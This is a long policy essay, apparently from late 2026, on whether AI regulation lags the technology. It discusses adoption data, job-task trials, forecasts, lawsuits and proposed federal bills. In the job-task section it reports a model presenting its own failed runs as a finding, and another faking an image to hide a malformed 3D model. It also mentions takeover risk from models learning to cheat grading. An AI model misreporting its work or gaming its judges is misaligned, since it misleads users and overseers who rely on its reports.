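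Slow adoption also eases the Collingridge dilemma, because harms can appear among the first users while the technology is still easy to change. A legislature that acts before then has to guess what the harms will be. According to a review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, Narayanan and Kapoor's view implies that new laws against catastrophic AI risks would be premature because they would aim at the wrong targets.

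However, Narayanan and Kapoor describe only what they consider the median outcome, and they don't estimate how likely faster ones are. A government could accept their median and still want a law in case adoption is faster.

### What the 2026 version concedes

Nineteen months later, Kapoor and Narayanan restated the position with Rishi Bommasani in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), as the three launched STABL, a non-profit research organisation. They still hold that how fast AI transforms society will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how fast capabilities improve. But they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available. They also take recursive self-improvement seriously enough to plan regular tests for it.

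Their most important concession for the law is that adapting to advanced AI will require "dramatic institutional change". The 2025 essay had stressed that society could control AI without drastic interventions. The difference is partly one of emphasis, because the essay mainly opposed drastic measures against superintelligence and already recommended resilience, a society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. Even so, on the newer view, slow adoption helps only if institutions use the time to reform.

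Kapoor and colleagues also want to remove some of the obstacles that make adoption slow. They criticise people who only observe that clinical trials will delay AI-designed drugs, and they ask how to make drug testing faster. If such reforms succeed, society will get the benefits of AI sooner, but regulators will lose some of the time that slow adoption was supposed to give them.

### AI at real jobs

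If the normal-technology argument is right, AI should do much worse at real jobs than its benchmark scores suggest. Epoch AI tested this in October 2026 by giving six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). It marked the results against the requirements it would set for an employee. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra came joint first, meeting 65% of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

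Hong and colleagues stress that 65% is still a failure, because Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of this work if a person had submitted it. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch repeated the trial in November with those two models and four others, and again none met the standard for an employee.

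Eleven tasks from one research institute are a small sample, and they exclude work that AI already does well. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch has since partly automated that work. If Epoch keeps removing such tasks, the average score could stay near 65% even as its staff hand over more of their work to AI.

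Hong and colleagues expect people to hand each task to AI once it fully meets the standard for that task. If they are right, a regulator who tracked only adoption would see little change while the quality of AI's work rose from 40% to 95% of what an employer needs, and might then see adoption rise suddenly.

The Remote Labor Index has recorded a sudden change in what AI can do. It tests AI on 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human judges compare the AI's work with what a paid professional delivered, and the score is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good. When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%, or six projects. By the following summer Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November 2026 Anthropic's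 announcement of Fable 5.2 reported a score of 41.3%, or 99 projects.

The rise is too large to be chance, but part of it comes from better software around the models rather than from better models. The Center for AI Safety gave Fable 5 up to 24 hours for each project, more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticised the work until it approved the result or the money ran out. Businesses can do the same, so the gain is useful in practice.

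A score of 41.3% also doesn't mean that clients have handed over 41.3% of their projects. Fable 5.2 fell short on the other 141 projects, so a careful client would still pay somebody to check its work. Checking is hard to automate. The Center built an AI judge, but it gave GPT-5.5 almost three times the score that human judges did. For one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom, although its actual 3D model was malformed. A judge could catch this only by opening the 3D file in the right program, and AI agents are still weak at that. Human checking is the kind of bottleneck that Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

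The index is little help in predicting when AI will be able to complete the remaining projects. Agents did no worse on projects that had taken professionals longer. METR's doubling time depends on longer tasks being harder, so it can't be extended to freelance work as a whole.

### Twelve minutes inside OpenAI

Naam compares benchmark trends with records of work inside OpenAI and Google, using models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index to estimate their time horizon on METR's tasks at 80% success. For the models the two companies had studied, this estimate was 33 times the horizon on OpenAI employees' tasks and 41 times the horizon on Google's. For the frontier on 1 September 2026, the estimate was 26.7 hours, which was 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. This implies horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google.

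The gap would look much smaller at 50% success. Naam's figures for OpenAI come from the company's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. If this figure and Naam's describe similar tasks, the 50% horizon was roughly two hours, or ten times the 80% horizon. On METR's tasks, the 50% horizon is only about five times the 80% horizon. OpenAI's agents can therefore do some fairly long jobs but are unreliable even on short ones. They also failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference (running finished models).

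Naam responds to three objections: the Epoch index may be a poor basis for the estimate, Anthropic may be far ahead of the two companies in the comparison, and some of the employees' tasks may have been impossible. The last objection is stronger than it sounds. Suppose that 15% of the tasks were impossible for anyone. To reach 80% overall, an agent would then have to complete 94% of the rest:

$$\frac{0.80}{1-0.15}\approx 0.94$$

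A few bad tasks could therefore make the 80% horizon look extremely short, so the ratio of 133 is a shaky measure of how much benchmarks exaggerate, though Epoch's trial also suggests that they do. The agents' reliability matters more to a regulator than the exact ratio. A bank that lets an AI agent decide on loans without supervision needs it to succeed far more than 50% of the time. Until agents are that reliable, staff have to check their decisions.

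### Fast uptake, light use

People have taken up generative AI quickly but use it for only a small part of their work. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, which reports nationally representative American surveys, found that 45% of people aged 18 to 64 used it by late 2024. It spread faster than the personal computer or the internet, measured from each technology's first mass-market product. But only 10% of workers used it every working day, and it assisted with between 1% and 7% of all working hours. Workers reported time savings equal to 1.4% of all working hours. *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, a review of the research, finds that the gains in individual studies have not yet convincingly appeared in national productivity statistics.

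The surveys are two years old, and use has grown a lot since. More than a billion people now use AI. Personal agents, which can act on a user's behalf, are spreading too. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October 2026 that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts for its Muse agent in a month and a half, according to the broadcaster CNA. That is less than 3% of the two countries' population, and some of those people may have tried it once and stopped. On 2 December OpenAI opened its Dots agents to anyone who pays $20 a month. Fortune reported that Dots can send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects.

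Consumer products face fewer of the obstacles that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. People can use a shopping agent without a procurement department's approval, and a company with hundreds of millions of users can offer all of them a new feature in one day. Grok's users could flood the internet with sexualised images within days because it was already part of a large social network. For products like these, the law may have only weeks to respond before a harm is widespread, even if hospitals and banks take years to adopt AI.

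Use also varies widely between occupations. Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* found the highest rate, 87.3%, among computer and information research scientists, followed by information security analysts at 85.4%. Average use across the economy can therefore be low even when use is very heavy in AI research and cybersecurity, where a small number of users can make a great difference.

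### Dangers that need few users

When a software company fixes a security flaw, it sends users a patch. An attacker who studies the patch can work out what the flaw was and attack people who haven't installed the fix yet. Epoch AI tested in a controlled setting whether GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, could do this with the Firefox browser, which has over 200 million users. On its own, the model built attacks that worked on six versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 each, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

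One criminal with $1,000 could use such a method even if few businesses had adopted AI. Slow adoption makes this danger worse, because defenders are safe only once they have installed the patch. AI can also help defenders find flaws and write patches sooner, but millions of people and companies still have to install the patches.

Keeping the best models private doesn't give the law much time either. Mantell and Stewart report that the best open-weight model on cybersecurity scores about as well as the best closed models did six or seven months earlier. If that gap holds, a hacking ability that first appears in a closed model will be in a model anyone can download about half a year later. California's SB 53 took almost twelve months to go from introduction to taking effect, and the EU took about eleven months to ban nudification apps.

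Biological misuse also needs few users, but a small group with a capable model would still have to get materials and do difficult laboratory work, which might delay or stop them.

Kapoor and colleagues have a reasonable answer to these cases. They expect capable models to stay widely available, so they want defences that work even when dangerous people have those models. Narayanan adds in his slides that trying to keep models out of most people's hands makes the eventual shock more sudden. But the defences must spread through society as well, and the argument that adoption is slow also applies to them.

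AI-driven AI research needs even less adoption, since it can happen within a single company. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) that it had an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined research under human direction, including tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, only three months after the EU's main high-risk duties begin. Udinmwen reports that some of its individual researchers have already spent up to $23,000 a day on coding agents.

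Real research also has bottlenecks. OpenAI says people still set its research priorities and judge which results to pursue, and it doubts that overall progress will keep pace with the growth in code and experiments. Kapoor and colleagues had frontier agents attempt open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. AI research may therefore not be fully automated for some time. But partial automation could still leave less time for regulation, and METR thinks AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic.

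### Three years or two decades

Forecasts of how much time is left differ widely. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming that this happens before 2100, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

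In November Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", Forbes Australia reported. He worries that training rewards models for getting high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to cheat the grading.

The two forecasts would give legislators very different amounts of time. The AI Act took 39 months from proposal to entry into force. At that pace, a law proposed today would enter into force after Christiano's three years had passed. The 2047 forecast would leave time for six such laws, one after another.

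But the panel and Christiano were forecasting different things. The panel's milestone is very demanding, because AI can't reach it while top professionals in even one occupation stay ahead. An AI system might be able to seize power without being better than the best therapists or teachers. Christiano also spoke of a high risk, not the most likely outcome, and many people would call a 20% chance of a takeover high. Somebody could therefore agree with both forecasts, expecting most professions to have decades to adapt but still wanting some rules for frontier developers within the next year or two.

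## Is slowness the real problem?

Extra time helps a government only if the government uses it. Congress had decades to regulate cars as they spread but passed no major safety law until 1966. Critics of the pacing problem often start from cases like this, but they agree on little else, with some wanting much more public control of technology and others much less.

### Was the law there first?

Sheila Jasanoff, who founded Harvard's programme in science and technology studies, thinks the picture of law trailing behind technology is wrong. According to Goñi's (2019) review, *Socio-epistemological challenges of democratic innovation*, her book *The Ethics of Invention* (2016) attacks three beliefs: that technology, once invented, has an unstoppable momentum, that only experts can manage it, and that nobody could have foreseen the harm. Anyone who holds all three has an excuse for doing nothing,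 because they believe nobody could have steered the technology.

Jasanoff argues instead that law and technology shape each other. Patent law and public funding help determine which inventions are worth pursuing long before a regulator sees a product. Tess Doezema and Nina Frahm apply this idea to AI in their *New Atlantis* essay, *How the State Built This AI Moment*. They list the national AI strategies that governments have written since at least 2017, along with tax breaks and research money. At least 26 of the 52 members of the EU's expert group on AI had ties to big technology companies.

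Doezema and Frahm also dispute the usual story that ChatGPT took the EU by surprise. They say the original proposal for the AI Act left out general-purpose models partly because large companies had worked to keep them out. If so, some of the apparent lag in that proposal was a choice. Their evidence is a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, so the claim would be stronger with a second source.

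*CRISPR Democracy*, a 2015 essay by Jasanoff and two colleagues in *Issues in Science and Technology*, also casts doubt on a favourite example of fast regulation. The American guidelines on recombinant DNA came out only two years after scientists called for a moratorium, but the essay argues that the scientists at Asilomar had narrowed the question. They discussed how to keep engineered organisms inside the laboratory and excluded ethics and biosecurity from the agenda. They did not consider releasing such organisms on purpose, because they felt unable to assess the risks, and a long and bitter conflict over genetically modified crops followed. Many American biologists also saw self-regulation as a way to head off legislation. So regulation may be fast because it leaves out the difficult questions.

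Someone could accept all of this and still think law lags. A government can fund AI research without knowing what next year's model will be able to do. EP Think Tank (2018) observed that by the time new regulations apply, they often address only a minor part of a technology's effects. Jasanoff's remedy could lengthen the delay, since she and her colleagues want public debate to continue "for as long as it takes" to build new norms. Open-ended debate is reasonable for editing human embryos, which a country can forbid in the meantime, but it is harder to defend for AI unless somebody has the power to hold back a model while the debate continues.

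### Four problems under one name

Lyria Bennett Moses, an Australian legal scholar, objects more narrowly that talk of a race treats law and technology as two runners whose positions we could measure. *Recurring Dilemmas* (Bennett Moses, 2007) instead describes four separate problems that new technology causes. The table gives one of her examples of each problem and applies the category to AI.

| Problem | Bennett Moses's example | AI example |
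|---|---|---|
| New conduct may need a special law | Limits on in vitro fertilisation | The EU's ban on nudification apps |
| Nobody knows how an old rule applies | Who is the "mother" when one woman supplies the egg and another gives birth? | Is it lawful to train a model on copyrighted books? |
| A rule covers too much or too little | US disability law might not protect a healthy worker whose genes predict disease | The EU's computation threshold ignores computation spent on each answer |
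| A rule's justification has gone | An 1872 Californian rule on paternity, written before blood tests and DNA tests | An invented rule that lets banks identify customers by voice, now that AI can clone voices |

The last category also includes rules about things people no longer do and rules that have become too expensive to enforce. For instance, a 1992 American law compensates copyright owners for copying onto digital tape but does almost nothing about copying over the internet.

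These problems need different solutions. A special law has to come from legislators, but a court can settle what an old law means, and an agency with the right powers can change a threshold. A faster parliament would help a lot when a special law is needed, but perhaps not at all when an old law is unclear, since a hasty statute creates new uncertainties.

Bennett Moses also shows why technology-neutral drafting, which some experts in the Delphi study favoured, can't remove the need for updates. Suppose a law requires cars to have anti-lock brakes. That is unfair to makers of other brakes that work as well, so the legislature sets a maximum stopping distance instead. If somebody then invents a car with poor brakes that bounces harmlessly off whatever it hits, the car is illegal even though it is safe. The legislature could keep making the rule more abstract until it reached "All must act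 so as to preserve human life", which would never go out of date but would give a car maker no guidance. The AI Act's requirement of "an appropriate level of accuracy" is a less extreme example of the same problem, which is why companies needed technical standards to apply it.

The best reply to Bennett Moses is that "falling behind" can be a fair description. Each of the four problems takes time to fix, so a backlog builds up if new ones arrive faster than courts, agencies and parliaments can deal with the old ones. She partly concedes this, since she accepts that the metaphor of a race contains an important insight. Her categories are still useful because they show which institution has the backlog.

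### Five and a half years to enforce an old law

Perhaps the backlog is short because most of the necessary law already exists. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson argues that the general law of injury, contract and crime is as ready for AI as it was for earlier inventions. Fraud, for example, is illegal whatever tool is used to commit it. New statutes tend to favour the big companies that help shape them. Dickinson gives the example of Mississippi, where the small network Bluesky stopped operating after a state law required social networks to verify users' ages.

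This view isn't confined to opponents of regulation. Alexander Pascal, who worked on AI policy in the Biden administration, thinks AI doesn't need an entirely new policy vocabulary, according to Harvard Magazine's *Harvard Expert*.

Copyright is a good test because one AI case has gone most of the way from harm to payment. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* (2025) sets out the facts. In early 2021 a co-founder of Anthropic downloaded Books3, a collection of 196,640 pirated books. The company downloaded at least five million more copies from another pirate library that June and two million from a third in July 2022. Three authors sued in August 2024.

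In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that training a model on the books was "exceedingly transformative" and therefore fair use, which American copyright law allows without permission. He ruled that buying printed books and scanning them was also fair use, but that keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not. The parties settled for $1.5 billion, and another judge gave final approval on 20 July 2026, as Fortune's *Anthropic to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books* (2026) reported.

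This case required no new law, yet it took about five and a half years from the first download to final approval, longer than the EU took to make its AI Act. Most of the delay, about three and a half years, came before anyone sued. Authors didn't know about the copying, so they could hardly object to it, and the Authors Guild called the scale of the piracy a "stunning revelation" when the judge described it. Having a law in place saves the time needed to enact one, but it still takes time to discover the conduct and enforce the law.

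The money is also slow to arrive. Anthropic is paying in instalments that run to September 2027, and several appeals followed the approval, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026). After costs, each claimed work should bring in about $3,127, which authors generally split with their publishers. That is roughly four times the $750 the settlement agreement gives as a common award, but about a fiftieth of the legal maximum for wilful infringement. The settlement covers 482,460 works, far fewer than the seven million copies Anthropic downloaded. Some copies were duplicates, but the settlement also excludes books without a properly registered copyright.

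The law did a little to prevent harm and a little to compensate people afterwards. According to the court, Anthropic had become "not so gung ho about" training on pirated books "for legal reasons". In February 2024, six months before the authors sued, it hired a former head of partnerships for Google's book-scanning project, and it later bought and scanned millions of printed books. The prospect of liability had changed Anthropic's behaviour, but it had not stopped the company from downloading the pirated books earlier, and the company kept those copies.

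The case did not remedy another complaint from authors. The Authors Guild says the ruling ignored the damage that a flood of AI-written books does to the market. A judge considered the law and decided that it permits the training, so this isn't really a lag. Other judges may disagree. The Next Web's *Judge signs off on Anthropic’s $1.5bn book piracy settlement* points out that the settlement sets no precedent, and dozens of similar suits are still in the courts.

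Compensation works tolerably well here because the victims are alive, the loss is mostly money and the defendant can pay. None of those conditions would hold if a model helped somebody start a pandemic. No company could pay for the damage, so the threat of a lawsuit would deter companies too little for a danger that large. A court can order a company to stop something dangerous before it causes harm, but only if somebody finds out in time and brings a case. For dangers like this, the existing law on damages is a weak substitute for rules that apply before a model is released.

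### What waiting is worth

Will Rinehart, who writes on technology policy for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, accepts that a gap exists between AI and the law but often sees no reason to close it. In *The Value of Waiting* (2025), he borrows the idea of a real option from finance. A company that may build a factory next year, but doesn't have to, owns something valuable, because it can first see whether anyone wants the product. A regulator who holds back a rule has a similar option, because it can decide later whether to act.

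An earlier version of the argument, on the blog Technology Liberation Front, takes three conditions from the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck. The decision must be at least partly irreversible, its benefits must be uncertain, and the decision-maker must be free to postpone it.

Suppose that a rule would cost companies $60 million, which they can't get back. There is a 50% chance that a new product is harmful. If it is, it will do $20 million of damage in the first year and $80 million later, and after a year everyone will know. A rule adopted now prevents all the damage but costs $60 million whatever happens. A regulator who waits adopts the rule only if the product turns out to be harmful, so the expected cost is

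$$0.5\times(20+60)+0.5\times 0=40$$

million dollars. Never regulating would cost half of $100 million, or $50 million. Waiting is best.

Now suppose that the harm is irreversible, in the sense that all of it becomes unavoidable during the first year. A later rule achieves nothing, so waiting costs as much as never regulating:

| Expected cost, $ million | Act now | Wait a year | Never regulate |
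|---|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of $100 million in harm; a later rule prevents most of it | 60 | 40 | 50 |
| 50% chance of $100 million in harm, irreversible | 60 | 50 | 50 |
| 10% chance of $1 billion in harm, irreversible | 60 | 100 | 100 |

Irreversibility makes the option worthless, but it doesn't by itself justify the rule. In the second row, the rule's drawbacks still outweigh the harm it is expected to prevent. In the third row, acting now is best even though the harm is unlikely, and would remain best for any probability of harm above 6%.

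That result assumes the early rule works. If a rule written with little knowledge had only a 50% chance of preventing the harm, acting now would cost $60 million plus half of $100 million, or $110 million, and waiting would again be slightly better. This is a serious point in Rinehart's favour, because nobody yet knows which rules would keep a very capable model under control.

The cost of the rule matters as well. Imagine that in the first row the rule cost only $10 million in its first year and $50 million after that, and that the legislature would repeal it if the product proved harmless. Acting now would then cost

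$$0.5\times 60+0.5\times 10=35$$

million dollars, less than waiting. Technology Liberation Front says that governments rarely strike rules from the books, but AI rules have not been so permanent, as Biden's order and the EU's postponed duties show. Duties to report incidents or disclose test results are among the easier ones to reverse, and they produce some of the information that a regulator would otherwise be waiting for.

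Rinehart's answer to people who say society can't wait is that governments already have plenty of tools, including consumer protection, product recalls and more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents relevant to AI. Rinehart thinks detecting existential risks matters more than preventing them. But detection helps only if there is time to act on the warning, and much of what officials would need to detect is inside the companies. Supporters of the real-options argument therefore have a good reason to back disclosure laws now, even if they oppose more burdensome laws.

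### A veto, and a vote of 99 to 1

None of these arguments depends on governments trying to act and failing. California's handling of SB 1047 is the clearest case of a government that could have acted and decided not to. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), the bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to submit safety plans to the state's attorney general. The attorney general could have held them liable if a model they controlled caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. Developers would also have had to be able to switch their models off. The legislature passed the bill in August 2024, about six months after its introduction, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

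Newsom's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024) agrees that the state can't wait for a major catastrophe before it acts. But it objects that smaller models might prove just as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered, and that the bill ignored whether a model was being used for something risky. Newsom added that any framework "needs to keep pace with the technology itself", in a passage quoted on the blog thezvi. He thus treated the speed of AI as a reason not to sign a law about it, much as Jasanoff would have predicted.

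Scott Wiener, the bill's author, replied that the governor had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. In the statement, published by the California State Senate, Wiener said the governor's office could have raised these points while there was still time to amend the text.

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which also singles out the developers of large models and pays little attention to how people use them, so the vetoed bill's focus on size was probably not the decisive objection. SB 53 had dropped the more contested duties, which suggests that the real disagreement was over how much to demand of companies. Newsom noted in his veto message that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were based in California, according to Fortune (2024). But the veto also fits Rinehart's argument fairly well. The state waited a year and got a law that has lasted so far,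 and no catastrophe happened in between, though nobody could have been sure of that outcome beforehand.

Some politicians in Washington have tried to remove state AI laws before Congress has agreed on a replacement. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the clause that July by 99 votes to 1. In December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and Congress has since considered further proposals to override them.

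Supporters of pre-emption, in which the federal government overrides state laws, say that companies can't reasonably follow 50 sets of rules for a product they sell everywhere. That is a fair argument for a single federal law, but a weaker one for cancelling state laws when no federal law is in place. A decade-long ban on enforcing state laws is also hard to explain as an inability of institutions to keep up with AI.

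Companies have spent heavily to influence these decisions. OpenSecrets, which compiles American lobbying disclosures, counted 648 organisations that lobbied the federal government on AI in 2024, up from 458 the year before. OpenAI's spending on federal lobbying rose from $260,000 to $1.76 million over the same period. Far more money has gone into elections. The political fund Leading the Future started in August 2025 with more than $100 million, about nine times the annual budget of the American government's AI testing centre. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

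These figures show how much the industry thinks is at stake, but not what it got for the money. The count of 648 includes organisations that want stricter rules. The industry has also lost some large fights, including the Senate vote.

### Can't or won't?

From outside, a government that can't act looks much like one that won't. Several kinds of evidence would help tell them apart.

The most direct test for slowness is whether officials had a workable text and the power to adopt it. California had both in September 2024, so the next year's delay was a decision. A second test is how quickly the same institution acts when it wants something. The Commerce Department took three days to restrict two Anthropic models in June 2026, and the EU postponed its own law in eight months. Both can act quickly, although these tasks were easier than writing a new system of regulation.

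What governments do after an obstacle disappears is also evidence of why they delayed. If they ask to postpone the EU's high-risk duties again after the standards are finished, missing standards were probably never the whole reason. If the duties start on time, the official explanation becomes more plausible. Drafts and internal memos would show whether a minister's objections came before or after meetings with companies, but governments seldom publish them.

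Some delays are clearly due to inability. Even with political will, a standards committee would still have to work out how to measure an AI system's robustness. Other cases involve both inability and choice, because a legislature can choose to deny an agency the means to do its job. The American testing centre, for example, can't evaluate every frontier model on its present budget, which Congress sets.

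Even where delay is clearly a choice, the pace of AI matters. People disagree in good faith about how much risk to accept, and democracies need time to settle this. A year of debate leaves the rules further behind when the technology moves faster.

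## Can governance be made faster, or development slower?

Governments can narrow the gap by shortening any part of the regulatory lag, and developers can do so by slowing down. By the end of 2026 there were concrete proposals for both, some with estimates of how much time they would gain.

### Promises and who enforces them

Gary Marchant, who helped make the pacing problem a standard topic, argues for soft law, such as guidelines and codes, in the Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021). Around 2006, some experts insisted that only hard law could govern nanotechnology. Fifteen years later, the United States still had no law specific to it. Soft law can be introduced much sooner, can apply across borders, and is easy to drop if it doesn't work.

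Marchant doesn't claim that soft law usually works. He and Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez compiled a database of 634 soft-law programmes on AI, and about two-thirds had no public mechanism for ensuring that their commitments were met. The more effective programmes had legitimacy and credible, indirect enforcement. For example, scientists who want to publish stem cell research in a top journal must show that they followed the agreed standards. Marchant expects AI to be harder, because some guidelines would cost companies money.

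A promise to pause development is hard to keep because pausing is very expensive. Leading developers' safety policies set capability thresholds, such as the ability to help build biological weapons, and commit the developers to stronger security and safeguards as a model approaches them, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. In August 2026, OpenAI concluded that Astra, an unreleased model, posed a "Critical" cybersecurity risk. Its policy required a pause at that level, and it stopped some of its work for two weeks, the first time it had done so for safety reasons (Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026)). Days earlier, Anthropic had insisted that its safety measures were good enough that it didn't need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

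In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, but in November it announced a delay three times as long as OpenAI's pause. OpenAI's written commitment probably mattered, but Anthropic delayed without one. Each company set the standard, judged its own model and chose how long to wait. Governments can't rely on such delays, because a company can withdraw its promise once keeping it becomes expensive.

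The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, from September 2026, has a similar weakness. It encourages steps such as giving outside evaluators employee-like access to AI companies, but it is only "morally binding", a phrase that Kornbluh (2026) quotes with some scorn in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*. In a letter that month from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), a coalition that included Consumer Reports and Public Citizen told Senate leaders that voluntary transparency reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow".

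Indirect enforcement might help, through either the labour market or the threat of regulation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then take more interest in it (Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). He is an interested party, and the method presumably works best for practices that are inexpensive to adopt. As for regulation, the Commerce Department showed in June that it could take a model off the market overnight, but Kornbluh reports that President Trump has since said the United States opposes "anything to control" AI. The threat will work poorly if nobody knows what would trigger it.

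Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that bank supervisors work only because the government can impose serious penalties. METR had no such power when Anthropic redacted its findings and dropped part of its study.

### Deadlines with consequences

The usual way to speed up hard law is delegation, in which legislators set the aims and an agency writes and updates the details. Senator Mark Kelly's framework, as Kornbluh describes it, would have the standards agency NIST, the national laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies define hazard levels for AI. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and each would require certain safeguards, much as laboratories must take stricter precautions with deadlier germs.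 The agencies would have six months to publish the standards.

Kelly's six months is very quick. The federal rules that GAO studied took four years on average, and the EU's first harmonised standard for AI took almost 41 months from request to legal effect. A normal 60-day comment period would take up a third of the six months before officials had read any comments. American agencies did meet a 60-day deadline in the summer of 2026, but only for a voluntary framework written without public comment.

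Agencies also miss deadlines, so Kornbluh wants default rules that take effect when they do, as in the American law on hazardous waste. In 1984 Congress set dates after which untreated hazardous waste could not be dumped on land, unless the Environmental Protection Agency had set treatment standards by then. This gave companies that might have fought the standards a reason to want them finished. The agency issued the last large group of standards in May 1990, the month the final ban was due.

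A default rule has to be strict enough that nobody benefits from delay, yet tolerable enough that legislators will let it take effect. The fixed date for the high-risk duties in the EU's AI Act worked much like a default rule, but the EU postponed it when the standards were late.

Delegating to agencies has become riskier in the United States. Kornbluh points out that the Supreme Court has told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of the law, and has let the president fire the heads of most independent agencies. A vague statute lets an agency update its rules quickly, but those rules are now easier to challenge in court and easier for a new president to reverse. A detailed statute reduces both risks but goes out of date sooner.

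A sunset clause addresses that problem by making a provision expire on a set date unless legislators renew it. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed overriding state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). An expiry date limits the damage from a bad federal rule, but at METR's latest rate, AI agents' time horizon would double ten times in three years. Sunset clauses also don't make the first rule arrive sooner. If Congress is deadlocked on the expiry date, useful rules lapse along with outdated ones.

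Kelly's hazard levels also tie duties to measured capabilities. Such a rule wouldn't become outdated the way the AI Act's computation threshold can, because a model that became dangerous through better methods would still reach the hazard level. Legislators could use the companies' own policies as a template. But capabilities are hard to measure. A developer can calculate how much computation it will use before training, but under a capability rule it may not know which duties apply until it has tested the finished model, and the tests may be inconclusive. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, supports giving the government power to block dangerous models but thinks disputes over its judgments are unavoidable while the science of risk assessment is so weak.

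### Where the federal proposals stand

By early December 2026 Congress had passed none of these proposals:

| Proposal | Main contents | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Obernolte and Trahan draft | Three-year override of state AI laws | Draft, June |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Independent audits, incident reports and risk assessments, with duties that depend on the developer's size | Introduced in the House, 23 July |
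| Senate negotiators' draft | Duty of care, power to block unsafe models, override of state laws | Draft, reported in September |
| Sanders bill | Permanent ban on superintelligence, new Department of AI | Unveiled 23 September |
| Cantwell framework | Six principles for laws and executive action | Outline, October |
| Kelly framework | Hazard levels and safeguards within six months | Framework, November |
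| Beyer-Jacobs bill | Government-assigned testers, incident reports, liability | Outline, 19 November |

The FRONTIER Act would set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The Senate draft would also override state laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Sanders has introduced a bill to ban AI "superintelligence" (Barrett, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, 2026), and Cantwell has outlined a governance framework for frontier AI (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI*, 2026).

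The Beyer-Jacobs bill, by Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and the Republican Celeste Maloy, is so far only an outline (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). It would have testers check models before release or broad internal use, which would close the gap that most current rules leave around internal deployment. The government would assign the testers, so a developer couldn't pick a lenient one. Developers would be liable for reasonably foreseeable injuries, and states could pass stricter laws.

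This last point may decide whether any bill passes. Amodei also wants federal law to be mainly a floor. So does Mowshowitz (2026), who says in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that he would accept only the narrowest override of state rules on frontier AI. But the industry wants a federal law largely because it hopes for a national standard that states can't exceed. If Congress replaces California's and New York's laws with a federal one that doesn't take effect for years, the country could have weaker rules in the meantime.

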